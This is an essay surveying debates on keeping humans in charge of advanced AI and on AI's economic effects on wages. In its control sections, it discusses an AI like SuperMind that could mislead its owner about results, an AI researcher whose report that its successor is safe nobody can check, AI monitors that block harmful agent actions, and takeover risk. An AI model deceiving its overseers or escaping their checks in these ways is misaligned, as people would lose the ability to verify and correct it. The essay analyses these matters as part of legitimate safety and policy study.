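Wanting people to stay in charge is much easier than saying how they could. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Yet Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* that Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Elon Musk, who expects people to be "like pet Labradors" beside such machines, has backed technology that would amplify the human brain with computers so that people keep an advantage.

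The online essay *What Success Might Look Like* describes what control might mean without such enhancement. In it, a woman called Alice owns a company run by a superintelligence called SuperMind. She cannot follow the details of what SuperMind does, and it deals with many other superintelligences in an economy too complicated for her to understand. She is still meaningfully in control of the company, and her society is in control of its future. The essay is meant to illustrate a successful outcome, not to explain how to bring it about.

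This is less strange than it sounds. The owner of an airline may be unable to fly a plane or inspect an engine, but she can choose the routes, see whether the planes arrive and replace the managers if they don't. She can do this because she can judge the results herself and hire other managers who don't take orders from the present ones. Alice would need both advantages, but SuperMind might be able to mislead her about the results, and if every possible replacement were a copy of SuperMind, dismissing it would change very little.

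Researchers who want to keep people in control often hope to use AI to supervise AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, has published one such proposal, which Mowshowitz summarises. Barak wants to monitor and control AI systems closely enough for people to remain in charge, and to keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. The aligned systems would then keep the others from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. The capability needed to do so can rise as defences improve. For example, a misaligned AI that could shut down a power grid today might fail once an aligned AI had repaired the grid's software.

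Barak thinks people will not manage this on the current path and will quickly lose control. Mowshowitz adds that the proposal would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz praises the post but concludes that it amounts to improving today's methods step by step and hoping for the best.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has also rejected the silent consensus, but he expects AI to do much of the work that human control would depend on. In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, he and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that he hopes to first build a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. He thinks this would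 be much easier than aligning superintelligence directly.

Under Leike's plan, people would keep final authority because they could still decide whether to use what the model discovered, but their decision would depend on the model's honesty. If the AI researcher reports that its successor is safe and no person can check the proof, the people who approve the successor are much like the minister with only her signature. Amodei calls AI incredibly valuable for alignment research but gives the same warning, that people may be unable to trust its work. Experiments on human oversight will have to test whether better methods of checking could solve this problem.

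### Leaving fully autonomous agents unbuilt

Some AI ethics researchers argued in 2025 that agents that work entirely without people should never be built. They supported this with a scale that grades an agent by how much its AI model controls what the surrounding software does next.

Suppose a shop uses a model to deal with customers' complaints. At the lowest level of the scale, the model summarises each complaint but does not affect what happens next. At the second level, it chooses which department receives the complaint. At the third, it picks a tool, such as the order database, and decides what to look up. At the fourth, it plans a series of steps, carries them out and decides when it has finished. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, so it can do things the shop's programmers never provided for. The researchers call only this highest level fully autonomous.

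They then consider values such as accuracy, efficiency, privacy, safety and trust, and ask what people gain and risk for each as agents become more autonomous. The shop's agent, for example, can save staff a lot of time only if it can read customers' personal details, and it might send those details to the wrong person before anyone notices. The researchers find benefits, but conclude that the risks to people rise as users give up more control. They worry most about safety, because an accident that kills people damages the other values too. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and officers prevented a disaster by checking other sources.

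They infer from this that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. But showing that risk rises with autonomy isn't enough to support that conclusion, because the benefits may rise too. Driving is more dangerous at higher speeds, for example, but few people conclude that cars should always be driven as slowly as possible.

The inference leaves out how severe a mistake would be. Suppose that letting an agent place orders without approval saves a shop $5 an order but raises the chance of a serious mistake from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If a mistake costs $2,000, the extra risk costs an average of $1.80 an order, and autonomy is worthwhile. If a mistake costs $1 million, the extra risk costs $900 an order, and the shop should keep the approvals. The inference is therefore strong for a missile-warning system and weak for the shop, at least while the shop limits what the agent can access.

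More human control does not always reduce risk, since people can introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Coding agents already operate at the top of the scale, routinely writing and running their own programs, though usually within limits set by a person or company. Forbidding this altogether would ban a large part of the software industry's daily work. A narrower rule might forbid agents from running new code where they could cause severe or irreversible harm, which is closer to what the argument supports.

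### Tools instead of agents

Other researchers have tried to design powerful AI that does not need to be autonomous. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. One service might design a molecule, another might predict its side effects, and a third might develop new services. Together they could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, including AI research, without any single system pursuing its own goals over many years.

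In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed a more restricted system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities to show its uncertainty. Scientists could use it to plan experiments. It could also monitor other AI systems by estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

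The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) relies more on law. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. AlphaFold is highly capable but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre would allow AI that is strong in one or two of these respects, hold developers strictly liable for systems that combine all three, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train or run a model. He proposes a training cap of 10²⁷ operations. The cap would need regular revision. If better methods cut the computing power needed to a third each year, a model that now takes ten times the permitted amount would fit under the cap in about two years.

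The best-known objection to all such designs predates them all. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools are under constant pressure to become agents, for two reasons. The first is economic, since a tool that recommends a trade has to wait for a person to approve it, and a rival's agent may have made the trade by then. The second is that an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to use its computing power, so it may become more intelligent than a system that passively receives whatever people give it. If so, a developer who insists on a pure tool will end up with a slower and less capable product.

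Events since then have mostly supported Gwern. As Transformer points out, the model behind the original ChatGPT could only answer a prompt with text, whereas the newest models can use computers on their own. Companies moved in that direction because customers wanted systems that could complete tasks, not because of any law.

A tool is also easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask a Scientist AI which action would most increase a company's profits, have a simple program carry out the answer, and then ask again. The whole arrangement would behave like an agent, even though Bengio's system would remain a tool.

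Drexler can accept part of this objection, because his services may act on their own within a limited job. A delivery robot that plans its own route does not need a long-term goal. Bengio's design can also be useful in a world full of agents, since it could guard against them. Aguirre answers that competition between companies depends on what the law allows. Liability would make the most dangerous combination expensive, much as it gave the insurer in the earlier example a reason to keep its human reviewers. These are reasonable answers to the economic argument within a country that can enforce its laws, but they do not address the argument about learning or stop a rival country from building the agent.

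### Calls not to build superintelligence

Limiting an AI's autonomy is different from limiting its capability. A coding agent may run unattended all day without being superintelligent, and a superintelligence might only answer questions. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped to found, published a statement about capability. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

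The prohibition could therefore end, unlike the rule against fully autonomous agents. It also puts the burden of proof on the builders. Amodei's objection to government by AI would not by itself require the prohibition, because he thinks people can build very powerful systems and still govern democratically.

Mowshowitz argued in December 2026 that this middle position does not exist. He had looked for alternatives to a handover and found that each either involved something worse or was too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence, which he considers no more doomed than a handover. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that a handover is unpopular and a bad solution but have nothing better. He says they speak vaguely of democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the rest.

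Human authority over AI might be unstable. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon finds it easy to oppose a handover in principle, but he observes that organisations have done best in recent decades by betting on machines, and that they end up giving more of themselves to the technology whatever their original aims. If he is right, a government that reserves final authority for people would be tempted every year to hand more of it to machines, and the temptation would grow as the machines improved.

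Barak's proposal is the natural counterexample, but it needs a cap on progress that nobody yet knows how to impose. Mowshowitz's preferred option, a ban, has a similar weakness, because it would have to hold despite competition between companies and countries for as long as superintelligence remained dangerous. Governments would have to track computer chips and inspect data centres, which could itself concentrate power. If they could enforce a ban, they could perhaps enforce Barak's cap instead and keep more of AI's benefits.

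A ban may be harder to agree on than a cap, but people could understand what they were enforcing. Inspectors may be able to judge for themselves whether a company is complying while its AI remains below superintelligence, but beyond that point they would increasingly have to rely on AI systems to assess whether other AI systems were safe.

Supporters of a ban also disagree about whether one company or country should stop before the others do. Alexander favours a global pause but opposes a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* gives the argument that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so people should also prepare for a world in which the race continues. According to this argument, it would then help if the leading companies employed people who take alignment seriously. If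 those people resigned, they might make a pause slightly more likely but would leave the race to developers who care less.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would give humanity an 85 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, while a continued race would give it a 50 per cent chance. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 54 per cent. If stopping alone raises the chance of a pause to 15 per cent but cuts the chance of surviving a race by a fifth, to 40 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 47 per cent. But if the chance of surviving a race was only 10 per cent, and stopping alone cut it by a fifth, to 8 per cent, the overall chance would rise from about 18 to about 20 per cent. Stopping alone therefore makes more sense the less hope there is for alignment during a race, and Alexander says that little hope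 of this is one of the assumptions the strategy needs.

Mowshowitz doesn't think this calculation settles the matter. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. He also believes researchers who resign and explain why do change minds. Some people in the industry might welcome outside pressure. Teslo told *The New York Times* that some people she met in San Francisco wanted an external force to stop them because they felt unable to stop on their own.

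A less drastic option is to slow down. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI with human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply when it matters more. He also wants shared safety standards and international coordination. Under his proposal, nobody has to decide today whether superintelligence should ever exist, but companies would have to give up some speed while they still have commercial reasons to keep it.

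## The case that AI will remain a technology people direct

Christiano wants developers to slow down because he fears an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a tool, doubt that it will gain the power to take over just by becoming more capable. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge of them. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they offer the comparison as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology. The prediction could be wrong even if the description is right, because AI could later stop being a normal technology.

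### Why better models take decades to change society

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the broader spread of its use, along with the changes in organisations, laws and habits that accompany it. Invention can be very fast, but diffusion is limited by how quickly people and institutions change.

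Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote he gave at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, illustrates this with factories. A single steam engine used to drive a whole factory through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the engine with a generator, which did not work. It took them 40 years to make good use of electricity's ability to go wherever a machine needs it. They had to rearrange the factory around the assembly line and change how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan thinks that companies treating AI agents as drop-in replacements for employees are repeating the owners' mistake, and that the reorganisation of work around AI has not really started, even in software engineering.

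Slow adoption can also slow invention, because developers learn from how their products perform in use. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the 2025 essay, contrasts the program AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars draw on about 20 years of work, because their developers have to try each version on real roads.

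Real-world trials matter most where mistakes hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the company Epic, that seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and courts to keep adopting AI slowly, partly because regulators will insist on it.

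Narayanan's team has also measured how reliable AI agents are. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example buys an agent that settles 70 per cent of claims correctly. If the agent always fails on the same kinds of claim, the insurer can let it handle the rest alone. If it fails unpredictably, somebody has to check every claim. None of the benchmarks the team examined distinguished between these two agents. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work or run without people, but only two of the three at once.

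### Capability and power

The essay's other main argument distinguishes capability from power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have inherited knowledge and tools. They argue that AI is another such tool, so a better model makes the people who use it more capable too.

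It also follows that a very capable system may have little power if people give it little. Developers can test systems before release, monitor them, install circuit breakers that stop them when they exceed set limits, and grant each one only the access its job requires. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard. Barak and Leike, who also want people to stay in control, are much less confident. But they are worried about systems far more intelligent than people, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect in the form that others imagine.

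Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few tasks resemble chess, where computers win because people calculate slowly. In many other tasks, they say, chance sets a limit that trained people have nearly reached. Nobody, however intelligent, will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny disturbances grow into large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

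If they are right, people will still have plenty to do. As machines take over tasks, more human work will consist of specifying what the machines should do and controlling how they do it, much as an operator controls a crane that does the lifting. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares this change with the Industrial Revolution, which redefined work almost completely.

In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan divided a software engineer's job into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing and fixing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. He said AI has reduced the time spent on the second part, and the other two have expanded to fill the time saved.

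Narayanan and Kapoor admit that firms will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end. They expect market forces to provide most of the restraint, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. This is true of the insurer only while it pays for the AI's errors and the AI still makes a lot of them. *Lab vs. Life* therefore reduces the essay to a prediction that AI will not quickly become general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to resist the temptation to remove themselves from the loop. Mechanize's founders would say that competition leaves people without that choice.

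### Co-superintelligence and the exception for a discontinuity

The 2025 essay barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, but the keynote discusses it at length. Narayanan distinguishes four achievements that people often group together: AI that builds its own successor, AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them guarantees any other. An AI might improve its successor by automatically testing thousands of small changes. Because speed and cost are easy to measure, this could make the successor faster and cheaper without making it more creative. Even if an AI designed brilliant drugs, they would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of patients.

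He hopes for "co-superintelligence". In his view, somebody from the ancient past would consider modern people superintelligent because of their knowledge and tools, and AI could take people further in the same way. He describes a race between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone, and he thinks people can make sure they win. Before his keynote, Weston and Foerster (2025) had used the word in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* for a narrower plan at Meta to build AI that does AI research together with human researchers, from the first idea to the experiments. They consider this safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves itself.

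Narayanan compares the change in people's work to the change from rowing a boat to steering a ship. Engines took over the physical labour, but ships still need people to decide where to go and how to get there. He expects AI researchers to spend less time building systems and more time evaluating them. He also opposes automating peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers, because that would let AI systems decide the direction of research.

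The comparison better supports the claim that people will keep final authority than the claim that most people will keep their jobs. The captain of a container ship is firmly in charge, but the ship has a crew of only about twenty, while a galley needed many more people to move much less cargo.

Narayanan wants to prevent companies without employees, like the one Ball describes. He says that a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, is "already dystopian" even if the AI is perfectly aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democracy. He thinks people who accept that future and hope alignment will make it safe are working against safety. He and Ball want similar things, although they disagree about how strong the pressure will be. The 2025 essay said that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policies. But if Ball is right about how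 profitable such companies would be, banning them would be fairly drastic, and Narayanan now says that the politics will be hard.

He adds that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He gives recursive self-improvement as an example of what might cause one, a possibility he takes seriously but does not worry much about.

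### The missing quadrant

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a nonprofit research organisation, and placed its outlook on a chart. The chart plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the slowness of organisations.

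People at the top left take the potential seriously but not the bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues call this technological determinism and attribute it to many heads of AI companies. They also attribute it to some of the industry's fiercest critics, because those critics put most of their effort into slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. People at the bottom right want to fit AI into existing professions and institutions. They understand the bottlenecks well but may defend even harmful ones, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. STABL belongs at the top right, with people who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues think few people hold this position.

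"Determinism" is an odd name for what the critics believe. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent superintelligence, so they hardly think society can only adapt to technology. But they think society would have little say once someone had built superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues are right that both groups care more about what happens in the laboratory than about hospitals, courts and schools.

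They investigate whether bottlenecks can be removed. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to change. That is sensible, but it means that the bottlenecks that protect people's role are not permanent, and STABL itself hopes to remove some of them. Some rules delay a trial for no good reason, but one that requires a doctor to examine the results also gives her a chance to stop the trial. Narayanan's objection to automated peer review shows that he recognises the difference, but regulators under pressure to speed things up may not.

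### Imitation and social technology

In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that researchers, companies and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate humans, an aim that goes back to Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a person. Workers whom such machines can replace lose the power to demand a share of what the machines earn. They keep that power if machines extend their abilities instead, because the work still requires them. Brynjolfsson calls the loss of this power a trap because people who lose economic power tend to lose political power as well, which leaves them with no means of changing course.

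Brynjolfsson also thinks building AI to imitate people is unambitious. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had pottery and tunics without effort but no modern medicine, because most progress comes from doing things nobody could do before.

His argument connects Acemoglu's call for pro-worker AI with Kulveit's worry about institutions that no longer need people. But the same machine can extend one person's abilities and replace another's. A crane lets its operator lift more and puts the people who used to carry the load out of work. A machine also doesn't have to imitate people to replace them. Chess programs play quite differently from humans, and they still came to do better without a human partner.

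The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi dispute the view that AI is an agent that might take people's place. With two colleagues, they argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) that large models let people use information that others have accumulated. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, compares the models with markets, bureaucracies and democracy.

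All of these summarise a reality too complicated for anyone to grasp, in a form that people can act on. A price reflects how hard something is to make and how much others want it, so a buyer does not need to know the details. An official form reduces a household to a few boxes. A language model summarises the statistical patterns in a vast amount of text. Every summary leaves something out. Developers train models to do well on average, so the models may do badly in unusual situations, or for small groups that the text hardly mentions, and may give no sign of it.

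Farrell and Shalizi think expecting machines to become gods or conquerors distracts people from studying how AI will change institutions. They say the singularity, the moment when technology transforms the human condition, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. But they also point out that markets and bureaucracies can be indifferent or hostile to the people they affect, even though they have no intentions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions have served people largely because they needed people to run them. AI could therefore weaken people's hold on society even if it never became an agent with aims of its own.

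### Slow does not mean never

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that they may be right about the pace of adoption but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than the technology. Earlier technologies gave human minds better tools, whereas AI does some of the thinking itself, so it may not belong in the same category as electricity.

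The argument from pace doesn't rule out a gradual handover of most decisions to AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year firms and governments hand over to AI 3 per cent of the decisions that people still make. After ten years, people would make about 74 per cent of the decisions they make now, and the change would look normal. After 40 years they would make about 30 per cent, and after a century less than 5 per cent. To show that the process would stop, Narayanan and Kapoor need their other argument, that people with AI will continue to outperform AI alone.

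*AI is Not Normal Technology* uses the history of chess to dispute this argument. In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet a group of AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. In 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. He later promoted teams of one person and one computer, and argued until at least 2017 that they beat the strongest computers. According to the paper, the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

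Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this happened in chess but say that most work is different. Speed does not explain every case in which machines outperform people, however. Human methods for predicting protein shapes had stalled at around 40 per cent accuracy when AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. This counts against the idea that experts are usually close to the limit of what is possible. It does not show that AI will direct itself, since biologists decide what to use AlphaFold for.

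The reply also objects that if any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the people who use it, people stay ahead by definition. That is a fair criticism of the claim that AI can never be more intelligent than people using it. It does not apply to the race that Narayanan described in Seoul, because researchers can test whether people add anything by comparing an AI-assisted team with the same AI working alone.

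The two testable predictions have fared differently. The reply cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting and projected that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than those forecasters, so a match would not quite refute them, but any meaningful improvement beyond that would. The evidence against their prediction about persuasion is weaker. In a 2025 study, GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponents, but changing people's minds in a debate is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

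Mounk raised a harder problem in his interview. Existing companies need a person to blame when something goes wrong, and they find it hard to reorganise. A new company designed around AI from the start might have neither difficulty. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with critics who accept his timescale but expect a larger transformation. If such companies did better than older ones, the older firms would close, and work could be reorganised without any of them learning to change.

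### The limits of responsible scepticism

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) sympathises with those who believe superintelligence will soon remake the world. He counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly but doubt that prediction. Williams thinks that even the strongest sceptical arguments, if sound, show only that the believers are wrong about speed and scale, not about the direction of change. Self-improvement might be slower, and superintelligence more uneven, than the believers expect. He adds that none of the arguments is decisive, so governments should take seriously the chance that the believers are right.

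Williams supports this with the forecasting record. In 2022, a group of forecasters with excellent past results gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won one in July 2025. He also cites the evaluator METR, which found that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Narayanan could reply that few businesses can use an agent that fails half the time. But METR also found that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the current acceleration. Narayanan would find this harder to dismiss, since the acceleration might be the early part of a discontinuity, though it is not one yet.

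In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Both sides can cite the result as evidence. Narayanan had said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science. He had also said that AI does best at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and proving a theorem is one of them. The result fits that rule but makes it less reassuring, because verifiable tasks include some of the hardest that people have ever attempted. Still, a person and an AI found the proof together, which is much what one would expect from the idea of co-superintelligence.

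### What would count against them

Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what will follow the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than today's. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. But they deny that self-improvement alone would produce superintelligence, because experiments, laws and institutions are outside the machine, which cannot remove them by redesigning itself. They also deny that companies run by AI are inevitable.

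New AI capabilities will not settle the matter, because the argument is compatible with rapid progress in capabilities. By the same logic, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to become more sympathetic to their view just because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. Open-ended research is a partial exception, because self-improvement would look much closer if expert reviewers began to accept papers written by AI agents. So far, reviewers have rejected the papers that agents wrote in tests by Kapoor's group.

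Evidence from use would count more against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. An industry might reorganise itself around AI in three years instead of thirty, or AI alone might clearly beat AI-assisted teams at forecasting elections. The strongest evidence against their view would be a company that ran without people in a field where mistakes are expensive, covered its own losses, and still did better than rivals whose staff used the same models.

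## Whether human work would keep its economic value

A company that operated without people would pay no wages. If such companies succeeded in every industry, people could live on their work only if someone would still pay enough for it to cover food and rent. Amodei expects comparative advantage to protect workers only at first. Economists who have modelled this find that wages could rise forever or collapse, depending mainly on whether machines will ever be able to do the last few tasks that require people.

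### When people are the bottleneck

Suppose a drug company has two equally important tasks. Machines design molecules, and people test them on patients. If A is the amount of design work and H the amount of testing, the company's output Y might be

Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/H)

With one unit each of design work and testing, output is 1. If better AI does ten times as much design work, output rises only to about 1.82, because most of the new molecules have to wait for somebody to test them. A thousand times as much design work would raise output to 1.998, and it stays below 2 however much design work the AI does.

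When A is 10, the testers' pay more than triples, from 0.5 to 1.65. In a competitive market, each task's share of income matches its effect on output. Doing 1 per cent more testing raises output by about 0.91 per cent, while 1 per cent more design raises it by only 0.09 per cent, so the testers earn about 91 per cent of the company's income, up from half. This is complementarity, in which more of one kind of work makes another kind more valuable, and its opposite is substitution.

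In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same reasoning to the whole American economy and call the scarce tasks "weak links". Software accounts for about 2 per cent of GDP. If AI became infinitely productive at everything software does today, and tasks were as hard to substitute for one another as in the drug company, GDP would rise by only about 2 per cent. Under the same assumption, infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 50 per cent. That gain falls to 18 per cent with the substitution figure they prefer, but GDP would more than triple if firms could swap tasks more easily. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to small differences in the substitution figure, which is hard to measure.

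Jones (2025) describes a single job as a collection of complementary tasks, so wages can stay high even after AI has taken over many of those tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that a computer can invert a matrix far faster than any mathematician, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### When machines can do the remaining task

The testers' high pay depends on machines being unable to test drugs. Suppose machines learn to test them, and one unit of computing can do one unit of either design or testing. A company with ten units of computing and one unit of human work would divide the eleven equally between the two. Output would rise from 1.82 to 5.5, but the testers' pay would fall from 1.65 to 0.5, because a tester who asked for more would cost more than the computing that could replace her.

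| Units of computing | Who can test drugs | Output | Testers' pay | Testers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People only | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | People only | 1.82 | 1.65 | 91% |
| 100 | People only | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 10 | People and machines | 5.5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 100 | People and machines | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

As long as only people can test a company's drugs, each extra unit of computing makes testers scarcer relative to computing and raises their pay. Once machines can test too, the company spreads extra computing over both tasks. Output keeps growing but the testers' pay does not, so their share of output shrinks towards zero.

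*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also advises Anthropic on economics, shows that this result is quite general. Restrepo assumes that machines will be able to do any useful work, including physical work, given enough computing, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. He then separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics may be supplementary.

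Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though not necessarily without human help. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but it cannot pay more than the computing needed to replace them would cost, or somebody would automate it. Workers do best to specialise in whatever takes machines the most computing, which may be something people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, rather than something they find hard, such as arithmetic.

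Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain performs, those computers could replace at most 100,000 people. He also cites estimates that computing could reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second in the very long run, which would make the contribution of eight billion brains negligible. But a machine may need far less computing than a brain to do a particular job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic, so wages in some occupations could reach the ceiling long before computing became that plentiful.

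The ceiling on pay can also rise if AI does scientific research. When Restrepo adds this to his model, better technology makes each unit of computing produce more, and his formula implies that a worker who matches a given amount of computing also earns more. Labour's share of income still goes to zero because output grows faster than pay. A person could therefore be much richer than today while contributing almost nothing to the economy as a whole. According to Restrepo, the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but in that future nobody would notice. This outcome is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

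### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything. He makes this argument in the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (reposted in 2026 with clarifications). It starts from the premise that computing will always be limited, so using it for one purpose means giving up another.

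In Smith's example, a unit of computing could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as productive a doctor as the human, but using it as a doctor would produce $1,000 less than using it as an engineer, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

How much a health worker earns when AI can do her job depends on the price of computing. Suppose her work is worth $200 to a patient, and AI could match it using a fifth of a unit of computing. If that computing would be worth $400 in engineering, hiring her is the better choice even at $200. But if people build so many data centres that the best remaining engineering project is worth only $500 a unit, a fifth of a unit costs $100, and no patient has a reason to pay her more than that.

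Matthew Barnett objected to arguments like Smith's in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), shortly before he co-founded Mechanize. He accepts that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, but says this guarantees only that they can find work at some wage. If an hour of a translator's labour produces as much as ten cents of computing, a client might hire her for nine cents an hour, and both would gain from the trade, as the theory predicts. Working 60 hours a week, she would earn $5.40 a week. For her to charge $20 an hour, the price of computing would have to rise 200-fold.

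Smith expects the price of computing to stay high, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for AI. He imagines people with incomes of $10 million a year happily paying $2,000 to see a doctor. His argument shows that computing will never be free, but not that its price will stay high enough to support human wages. In the drug company example, once machines could do both tasks, a unit of computing was worth 0.5 whether the company had ten units or a hundred. Restrepo adds that people often misremember the theory of comparative advantage. When one side is much larger than the other, each side need not specialise in what it does relatively best. The larger side may then produce everything, and its costs set the prices.

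*Why I'm worried about job loss*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that comparative advantage does not determine how many jobs exist or who receives the gains. A few people could have excellent jobs while most have almost nothing to sell.

### Land, energy and the fate of horses

Smith is more cautious than his title suggests, and what happened to horses worries him most. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived. Their food had become cheaper, but the city land and human attention they needed were worth more in other uses. People can live without computing, but they need land and energy, which data centres also use. Smith therefore favours limits on how much of either AI may use. He also thinks the danger may be remote, because computing depends on much besides energy, including chip factories, whose cost has historically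 doubled about every four years.

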